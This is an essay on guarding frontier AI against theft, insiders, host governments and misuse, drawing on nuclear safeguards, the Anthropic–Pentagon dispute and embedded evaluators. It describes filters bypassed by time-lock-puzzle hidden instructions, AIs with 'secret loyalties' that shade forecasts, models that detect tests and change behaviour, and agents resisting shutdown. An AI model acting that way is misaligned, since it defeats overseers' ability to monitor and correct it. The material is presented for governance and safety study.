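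The attackers the agenda covers include criminals who might exploit AI, hostile states, AI agents that attack the computers they run on, and company employees, whom it recommends vetting. Three of its contributors work at Irregular, a firm that sells security testing and audits, both of which the agenda recommends. The paper discloses this commercial interest, and independent reviewers checked whether it had affected the recommendations.

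In its policy proposal, Anthropic says that frontier developers should defend against much the same attackers, including "well-resourced state actors" and threats from outside and inside the company, and should test their defences regularly. In a related framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the law treat the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". The Mythos case would not have counted under that clause, because the group used the model without removing anything.

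These are proposals for what the law should require of every developer. Anthropic has also delayed its own training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the company had put off training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

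The company's share prospectus describes what is probably the same delay and links it to the risk of weight theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the prospectus warns investors that safety measures may slow Anthropic relative to its competitors and affect its revenue. This commercial risk makes the delay better evidence of serious intent than a written promise. But Anthropic's managers will decide whether the security is good enough in January, and outsiders will struggle to judge whether they are right.

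### Host governments and company leaders

None of these schemes lists the host government or the company's own leaders as an attacker. RAND's scale ranks attackers by ability, so a host government's hackers could fit at the top. But a host government can also order the company to hand over the model, and encryption can't protect the model if the company agrees to decrypt it. In the July agenda, the government is a partner that shares secret intelligence about threats and helps to pay for defences, while Anthropic's proposal would make the government the supervisor.

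Anthropic's threats "inside the company" could in theory include its leaders, but in practice they approve the security programme, choose who has access, and can change the rules. Amodei (2026), one of those leaders, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

Anthropic has a check on its leaders outside its security programme. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, and whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The trustees could therefore help to replace a chief executive who misused the model, but they would first have to find out about the misuse, and the power to elect directors doesn't give them inspectors to monitor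 how the model is used.

Wasil and colleagues came closer to proposing one in 2024. They recommended that the US government place auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and give them privileged access to security information. These auditors might catch a company's leaders breaking the rules, but they would be badly placed to report the government they work for, and the threats in the paper come from foreign thieves, malicious users and the AI itself.

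The US National Security Agency's reported access to Mythos shows why this gap could matter. SiliconANGLE reported that the electronic spying agency already had authorised access by late April 2026. The agency defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If the limit to defensive work applied to it, someone would have had to check what it asked the model to do, because its approval as a user would not show whether its work was defensive. There is no public evidence that it broke such a limit.

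Anthropic's policy proposal would also have developers give a designated agency details of their security on request. This is sensible if the agency wants to help keep thieves out. But a government might want the model for itself, which is a less remote possibility since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, and it could use the same details to learn how the company guards the model. Iran objects to telling inspectors where its uranium is for a similar reason.

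## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026: a host state claims wider use

Unlike the group that got into Mythos, which had no right to use it, the Pentagon was one of Anthropic's customers. In early 2026 it demanded to use the company's main AI model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The government responded by labelling the company a risk to national security. By late November one federal court had struck the label down, and another had upheld a second version of it under a different law.

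### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use already allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence with Claude and to use it for offensive hacking, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

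In autumn 2025 the Pentagon planned to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards defence needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because Claude would have to be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

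Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. His formal decision, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On the morning of 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract.

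Anthropic stood to lose at most $200 million over two years if the Pentagon simply cancelled the contract, but it feared that its punishment, the designation and the ban on contractors, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it.

### Two laws and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

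| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement power that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation and related orders, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September |
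| What comes next | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

Lin's March injunction was temporary and restored the situation that existed before Trump's announcement. As Semafor pointed out, it left the Pentagon free to find other contractors. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court had ruled.

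In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the case. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2010 law was about hostile sabotage and did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, the government was expected to appeal against this ruling too.

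The Washington court had been more cautious from the start. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its September ruling rested on its reading of "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the definition depends on what the company does, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

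Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she took it to mean deliberate subversion, and she did not think this covered a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them.

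### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth's main argument was that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say over a technology company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

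As an example of such a veto, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. If that is accurate, it is a good reason to want a different supplier, since an officer can't wait for a company to return a call during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions.

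The Pentagon also said it feared that Anthropic might disable Claude. After the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

It is undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down Claude after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems. The Washington court replied that the military cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". The military will want new versions, and Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the judges, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

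The court has a point about future versions, because the Pentagon's tests of each new model could miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But that is true of every other supplier's models too, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin traced that distrust largely to the company's statements in the press.

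Anthropic said it was describing the limits of its product and did not want to make military decisions. It had a separate reason for each of its two bans. One was that it did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose whom to kill. The developer probably knows better than anyone else how its model fails, so a customer should want this sort of warning from a supplier, though it would apply less as the models improved.

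The argument about surveillance is more political. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency can lawfully hold millions of separate records about where people go, what they buy and whom they meet. In the past nobody had the staff to combine them into a file on every citizen, so the law had little need to forbid it. A model like Claude could combine them, and each step might still be lawful. This seems to me a real gap in the law, but deciding how to fill it is more a legislature's job than a supplier's.

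The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, draws roughly that conclusion. It supported Anthropic in the Washington case, in a joint brief with free-speech and libertarian groups, but it argues that Congress should settle the matter, not the company or the Pentagon. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind every agency and cover every supplier's model, while Anthropic's terms cover only Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth broke with Anthropic. Until Congress acts, however, the Pentagon can use the technology, and even a good law needs someone who can find out whether agencies are obeying it.

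### The request to pause cryptography research

Later in 2026 another part of the US government asked AI companies to do less. The request concerned scientific findings, not the use of Claude in weapons. Researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing their progress with the administration since the summer. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

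*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused work at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December that mentions neither a request nor a pause. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies said they would move their systems to these standards by mid-2027. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same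 discoveries. This argument seems at odds with the reported pauses, though a company can comply with a request it thinks unwise.

The NSA is now considering further rules that might require people in the industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and might let the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

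If only the NSA knows about a weakness, it can spy on anyone who has not repaired it. A first look meant to keep a discovery from thieves could therefore also give the host state a private use for it. Nothing public shows that the NSA has done this with the new findings. On 2 December it warned the public to change to the newer encryption, sooner than the companies had expected, which makes the old weaknesses less useful for spying.

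### Is this diversion?

The Pentagon dispute resembles diversion because the demand came from the custodian's own government. Iraq's guards at Tuwaitha worked for the government that planned to take the reactor fuel, and Anthropic is subject to the laws of the government that wanted wider use of Claude. If Hegseth had invoked the Defense Production Act and the courts had allowed it, Anthropic would have had to supply the model.

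Anthropic also had no way to check how the Pentagon was already using Claude, because it could not see what military staff asked Claude to do. Its two bans were promises in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic was like a country that sells uranium for peaceful use but has no right to send inspectors.

But the Pentagon's demand differed from diversion in important ways. It broke no treaty, and Hegseth openly asked to change the terms, as a customer may. The new terms would have covered only lawful uses. Claude was already in use on classified systems, so the military was not trying to seize a civilian product. And when Anthropic refused, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, which is close to the opposite of diverting it.

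An elected government may also have the better claim to decide. This is mainly an argument against giving the final word to Amodei, who could change his mind or lose his job. Anthropic itself had dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations. The argument gives only weak support to letting one department define its own limits, because Congress and the courts are part of the government too.

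Nuclear safeguards do not forbid a weapon state from using its own uranium in bombs, so even under nuclear rules the United States would not be at fault here. Calling the Pentagon's demand "diversion" would hold military AI to a stricter standard than military nuclear material. Someone might defend that standard, but they would need an argument other than the nuclear comparison.

The word would fit better if the Pentagon had signed Anthropic's two exclusions and then secretly ignored them. No public evidence suggests it did. The threat to use the Defense Production Act falls in between, because it was open and possibly legal but would have overridden limits the custodian had set.

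Who received the promise also matters. Anthropic's bans were terms between the company and the Pentagon, which the two could agree to change. If a custodian had promised other countries that nobody would use its scientific AI for weapons, the host state would have no right to release it from that promise. An order to allow weapons use would then look much more like diversion, even if it were lawful under the host state's own law.

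### What held the government back

Anthropic could refuse to give up the terms in its contract, but the refusal protected only its own model. The Pentagon could go to another supplier, and Hegseth told Amodei that it had many to choose from.

The courts did more, although they were slow. Lin's first injunction came 27 days after Trump's announcement, by which time several agencies had cut off Claude. The two courts ruled on how the government had treated Anthropic after it refused, and they disagreed. Neither decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

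Public statements by Trump and Hegseth made Anthropic's lawsuit in California winnable. Trump called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media, and Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance". Lin treated these posts as evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech. If officials had let the contract lapse and said nothing, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case, because the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

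These checks would work badly against a secret demand. The discussions about cryptography stayed private for months. VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government handled the encryption problem. Secrecy made sense in that case because early news of the weaknesses would have helped attackers. But it could also hide an order to use a model for something its makers had ruled out, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

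Anthropic could sue its own government, win support from former judges and retired military officers, and stay in business while it waited for a ruling. A custodian elsewhere might not be able to do the same. If the state were its main customer, it could hardly afford to refuse, and if judges in its country seldom overruled the government on security, suing would achieve little.

The American checks also mainly protect Americans. Anthropic's ban covered mass surveillance of Americans, while its terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. IAEA inspectors check a state's use of nuclear material on behalf of other countries, but nobody in either courtroom had that role for the Pentagon's use of Claude.

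## Which threats the custodian of a scientific AI must address

A defence ministry or a thief might want an AI that only answers questions, even though it could not fly a drone by itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories to work out how probable each answer to a question is. Developers would train the system to explain why people write what they do, whereas today's chatbots learn partly by imitating what people write.

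The proposal aims to stop people from losing control of AI. An AI agent, which pursues a goal, can go wrong because its developers stated the goal badly, or because it learned a slightly different goal that passed every test. Almost any goal also gives an agent a reason to gain resources and resist shutdown, since both help it to succeed. Bengio and colleagues would give the system no goal and have it answer as though it did not exist or could not affect events, so that it does not steer events through its forecasts.

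But an honest answer helps whoever asks for it. A vaccine researcher may ask which mutations would let a virus escape a vaccine, and someone planning an attack would get the same probabilities. A user can also supply the goal that the system lacks. Suppose a user wants some outcome G and can think of a thousand possible actions. The user asks for

P(G | action)

for each one, carries out the action with the highest figure, reports what happened and asks again. The system has only answered questions, but the user and the system together pursue G much as an agent would. Bengio and colleagues want scientists to turn predictions into experimental designs, which is a harmless use of the same ability.

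They recognise misuse as a danger, and one of their three intended uses for the system is as a guardrail. (The others are helping human scientists and helping to build smarter AI safely.) The guardrail would estimate the probability that an action or answer will cause harm, and block it if that probability is above some limit. But somebody has to set the limit and keep the guardrail switched on, and a thief with the weights could run the model without it.

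A later essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), divides the catastrophic risks of AI into destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Removing an AI's goals addresses only the loss of control. Physical protection roughly matches the threat from weak actors, and safeguards match the threat from strong ones, although a foreign intelligence service is a strong actor that steals. An AI that turned against its custodian would be a loss of control, for which uranium offers no useful comparison.

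### An institute with three copies

Suppose an institute runs a scientific AI for researchers in many countries. It has three copies of the weights: one on the computers that answer questions, one on a standby system in another city, and one on encrypted disks in a safe. Ten engineers can reach the weights. Another 200 approved users can only send questions. The institute has promised the governments that fund it that nobody will use the system for weapons.

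| Adversary | What they take | Nearest nuclear measure | Who could notice | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside thief | The weights, or a login | Barriers, alarms and guards | The institute's security staff | The institute, then the police |
| Insider | The weights, or unauthorised use | Two-person rule, separated duties | Colleagues, and whoever keeps the logs | The institute, then the police |
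| Foreign intelligence service | The weights, and the know-how to run them | Physical protection backed by the state | The host state's counter-intelligence service | The host government |
| Approved user with a harmful question | An answer | Checking actual use against declared use | Staff who review questions | The institute, by closing the account |
| The director | Private use, or control over the answers | Safeguards | An outside inspector, or an employee who speaks up | The board, a regulator or a court |
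| The host government | Use that the institute had promised to prevent | Safeguards | Inspectors who answer to other governments | Other governments, and perhaps a court |

Keeping three copies of the weights makes theft easier. If a state splits 30 kg of uranium equally between three stores, a thief who breaks into one can take at most 10 kg, but a thief who steals one copy of the weights gets the whole model. If each site independently had a 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a year, the chance of the model being stolen would be 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%. The institute might do better to give up the standby copy and accept longer breakdowns.

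The institute can enforce the two-person rule against insiders more strictly than a uranium plant can. It can split the key to the weights between two engineers, so that neither can open the file alone. It can also have a third person keep the log, so that neither engineer records their own access. Leonid Smirnov could hide his thefts at Luch because he both handled the uranium and kept the accounts.

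A foreign intelligence service could send hackers, threaten an engineer's family and recruit a user in the same year. Gekker and colleagues accept that no company can deal with such threats alone, and they want public money for protections that no company could justify commercially. The institute would then depend on the host government for its security, although the table also lists that government as an adversary.

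#### The user with permission

An approved user can ask a harmful question without stealing anything. The institute's main defence is to review what people ask, but the volume of questions makes this difficult. If each of the 200 users sends 50 questions a day, the institute receives about 300,000 a month, of which perhaps only one is part of a weapons project. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of innocent questions would raise about 3,000 false alarms that month, and the reviewers might soon start dismissing alarms, as the guards at Y-12 did. The institute could reduce the number by asking users to declare their research in advance and then reviewing mainly the questions outside it. That would not catch a vaccine researcher who asks about vaccines to help build a weapon.

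No filter may be able to catch everything. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that take anyone else a long computation to open. In a well-known version, the key to the message is

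x^(2^T) mod N,

where N is the product of two large primes. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Everyone else has to do T squarings one after another, and adding more computers does not speed this up. The sender chooses T so that the model has time to open the message and the filter does not.

The proof relies on a model that solves such puzzles and then follows the hidden instructions, a setup that Ball and colleagues admit may look contrived. It doesn't show that anyone could fool a particular scientific AI this way. A second theorem shows that in some settings, even a filter with more computing power than the model can miss harmful answers.

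Ball and colleagues use these results to argue against Bengio's guardrail, asking why a trustworthy scientific AI would need a second AI to check its output. The institute can reply that a trustworthy model can still give a dangerous answer to an untrustworthy user. The best filter may be the scientific AI itself, asked how likely its answer is to help someone build a weapon, because it would have as much time to decode a hidden message as the model that answers. But even a filter that judges questions very well may have little information about the person asking, so the institute still has to vet its users.

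#### The director and the host government

The director could approve a friend as user number 201, exempt an account from the logs, or order the engineers to retrain the model. *Extreme power concentration*, a research profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. It also describes "secret loyalties", in which an AI seems to behave normally while serving one person or a small group. In its fictional scenario, a council of officials and company executives oversees American AI development, and the council's AI systems subtly favour one company. When the president proposes blocking that company's merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

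A scientific AI could be dishonest in this way without having any goals of its own, if someone trained it to shade its forecasts. Suppose the director had it say 55% on one topic whenever the right answer was 50%. An inspector could compare the forecasts with what later happened. To have an 80% chance of spotting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the inspector would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 784

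forecasts on that topic. For company mergers this might take decades. An inspector who could find out that someone had retrained the model would get an answer much sooner.

The institute's own staff would struggle to act on what they found. As at NUMEC, their reports would go to the person under suspicion.

The host government could order the institute to open an account for a weapons laboratory and keep it secret. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs include control seized by "policy, force or coercion" among the ways one actor could gain a sudden advantage from AI, and they call the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic a warning shot. Anthropic could argue with the Pentagon in public, but the secrecy order would prevent the institute from doing the same.

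The institute can therefore deal with outside thieves and most insiders by itself, and can limit the harm from approved users. It needs its government's help against a foreign service. Checking the director requires an inspector whom the director can't dismiss, such as a national regulator. Only someone who answers to other countries could credibly check the host government.

### What an inspector could check

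An IAEA-style inspector could verify the three declared copies in an afternoon by computing a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from the whole file, and for practical purposes it changes if anyone alters a single weight. If this month's hash matches last month's, nobody has retrained that copy. This is a stronger seal than any on a uranium cylinder, but the inspector also has to confirm that the computers answering questions are running the same file.

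The hash would not show whether a fourth copy existed, so the inspector could establish that the institute's declaration was correct but not that it was complete, as in Iraq before 1991.

Chips are easier to count, so many proposals for controlling AI start with them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material. The comparison is plausible because the supply of chips is so concentrated. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

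But counting chips would do more to limit the training of new models than the use of a stolen one. A one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of ten 100-gigabyte chips, with perhaps a few more for working space, while training a leading model takes many thousands. An international inspectorate might notice a secret data centre, but a weapons laboratory could run a copied scientific AI on equipment that fits in a cupboard.

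#### Does the inspector have to be as clever as the system?

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee. A court that wants to understand a simple sentencing program can order the company to disclose how it works. Disclosure may not be enough for the most capable models, because some detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost compared six existing ways of governing technology, including IAEA inspection, and found that their legitimacy suffered more consistently than their capacity to make corrections. He made all the ratings himself, and he notes that the most capable systems in his sample may also have had the weakest institutions.

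The skill an inspector needs depends on what they are checking. Weighing a can of uranium takes modest skill, and an IAEA inspector can do it without being able to design a better reactor than the operator. Similarly, an inspector at the institute needs no great scientific insight to find an account that isn't on the approved list, a gap in the logs or a changed hash. These checks would catch the director's friend and perhaps the government's secret account.

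Judging whether a set of answers helps someone build a weapon is much harder, especially if the system knows chemistry that no human expert does. The inspector could ask the scientific AI to explain the answers, and Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to question it about each step of an argument. This would help against a dishonest user. But if the director is the suspect, the inspector has to establish that nobody has tampered with the system before relying on its explanation.

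### Proposals for international inspection

The proposals in Hatz's review differ in how much power states would have to give up. In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an international body similar to the IAEA. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have member states regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and keep chips and other essential inputs from non-member states. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive a 1946 American idea, under which an international organisation would itself control the most dangerous activities.

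These schemes would affect the institute in different ways. National regulation under Chips for Peace might catch the director, but the host government would be regulating itself. An IAEA-style body could send foreign inspectors if the host state had agreed to admit them. International control would remove the host government's legal authority over the model, but the building would still be in a country with its own police and army.

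States have rejected such ideas before. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union turned it down. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the groups Hatz reviews, think the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They expect a similar reaction to any AI plan that preserves one country's lead. In their view, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb.

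Critics quoted in the review also object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies develop most of it. Hatz replies that we can learn from a nuclear policy even if it would fail for AI. This seems right for inspection. Understanding why counting copies of the weights would fail helps identify what an inspector could count instead, such as accounts, log entries and chips.

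### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

No international inspector has yet entered an AI company under any of these schemes, but private inspectors have. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

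Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety-relevant information, because some would help malicious users or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see that information and report their conclusions. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

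These are good terms for a voluntary arrangement. But three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

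Liam Byrne, chair of a UK House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Governments on the IAEA's Board also rely on inspectors' conclusions without seeing every operator's records, but they supervise the agency, while METR answers to no government. In the September article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The article also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that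 hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not own shares in the company would not address these ties. Still, the ties don't show that METR has softened a finding, and its open statement about the redactions is some evidence that it hasn't.

#### Four assessors with narrower access

Altman made a similar pledge of "employee-like access" to OpenAI in September. The first agreements, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, cover four organisations, each with a limited task.

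Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

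Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, for which Transluce is not taking payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can tell the public what OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

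Some of these terms are less odd than they look. States, for example, can also turn down individual IAEA inspectors. The ban on publishing results about models used only inside OpenAI is more serious. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A director with bad intentions would probably also want the best unreleased model.

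Access to employees is also limited. If someone approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's prior approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under these rules, Frits Veerman, who noticed A. Q. Khan's copying, would have had trouble telling an inspector about it.

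Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge.

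The four tasks at OpenAI mostly concern how models behave, so none of the assessors is responsible for finding out whether an executive or a government agency is misusing a model. Apollo Research warns in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* that such programmes may achieve little if companies don't give the findings much weight in their decisions. An IAEA inspector's findings can go to the Security Council, whereas an assessor at OpenAI can publish or complain to the safety committee, but then relies on others to act.

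### Which should come first?

A security specialist might tell the institute to protect the weights first. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put a strategy against theft and sabotage by other states at the top of their list. The institute can't recall a stolen copy, and its promises don't bind the thief. Inspectors could spend years checking the three official copies while someone abroad used a stolen fourth copy to design weapons.

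Secrecy has limits, though. In Hatz's summary, Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and argues that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would leave rival AI teams close behind. His evidence concerns ideas more than large files. A company can slow the copying of a terabyte of data in ways that don't work for an idea in someone's head, but a rival that has the ideas can train its own model.

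The opposite view is that the institute should first guard against its own leaders and its host government. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, partly because a group that gains power through AI could use AI to keep it. By its count, only a few dozen people are working on this problem. Better security against theft can make it worse, because the people who control a model have a greater advantage when nobody else can steal it.

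Stead and Hobbs add that leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A president needs generals, and the institute's director needs two engineers to open the weights. If AI systems take over the engineers' work, the director will have fewer people to persuade and fewer who might object.

This argument also has weaknesses. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that power may stay spread out without special effort, that concentration might reduce some other risks from AI, and that badly planned attempts to prevent it could backfire. The definition of extreme concentration in Stead and Hobbs is also demanding, because it requires a small group to irreversibly disempower most people. A director who sells forecasts to a friend falls far short of that definition, but the institute should still want to catch the director and would need the same logs to do so.

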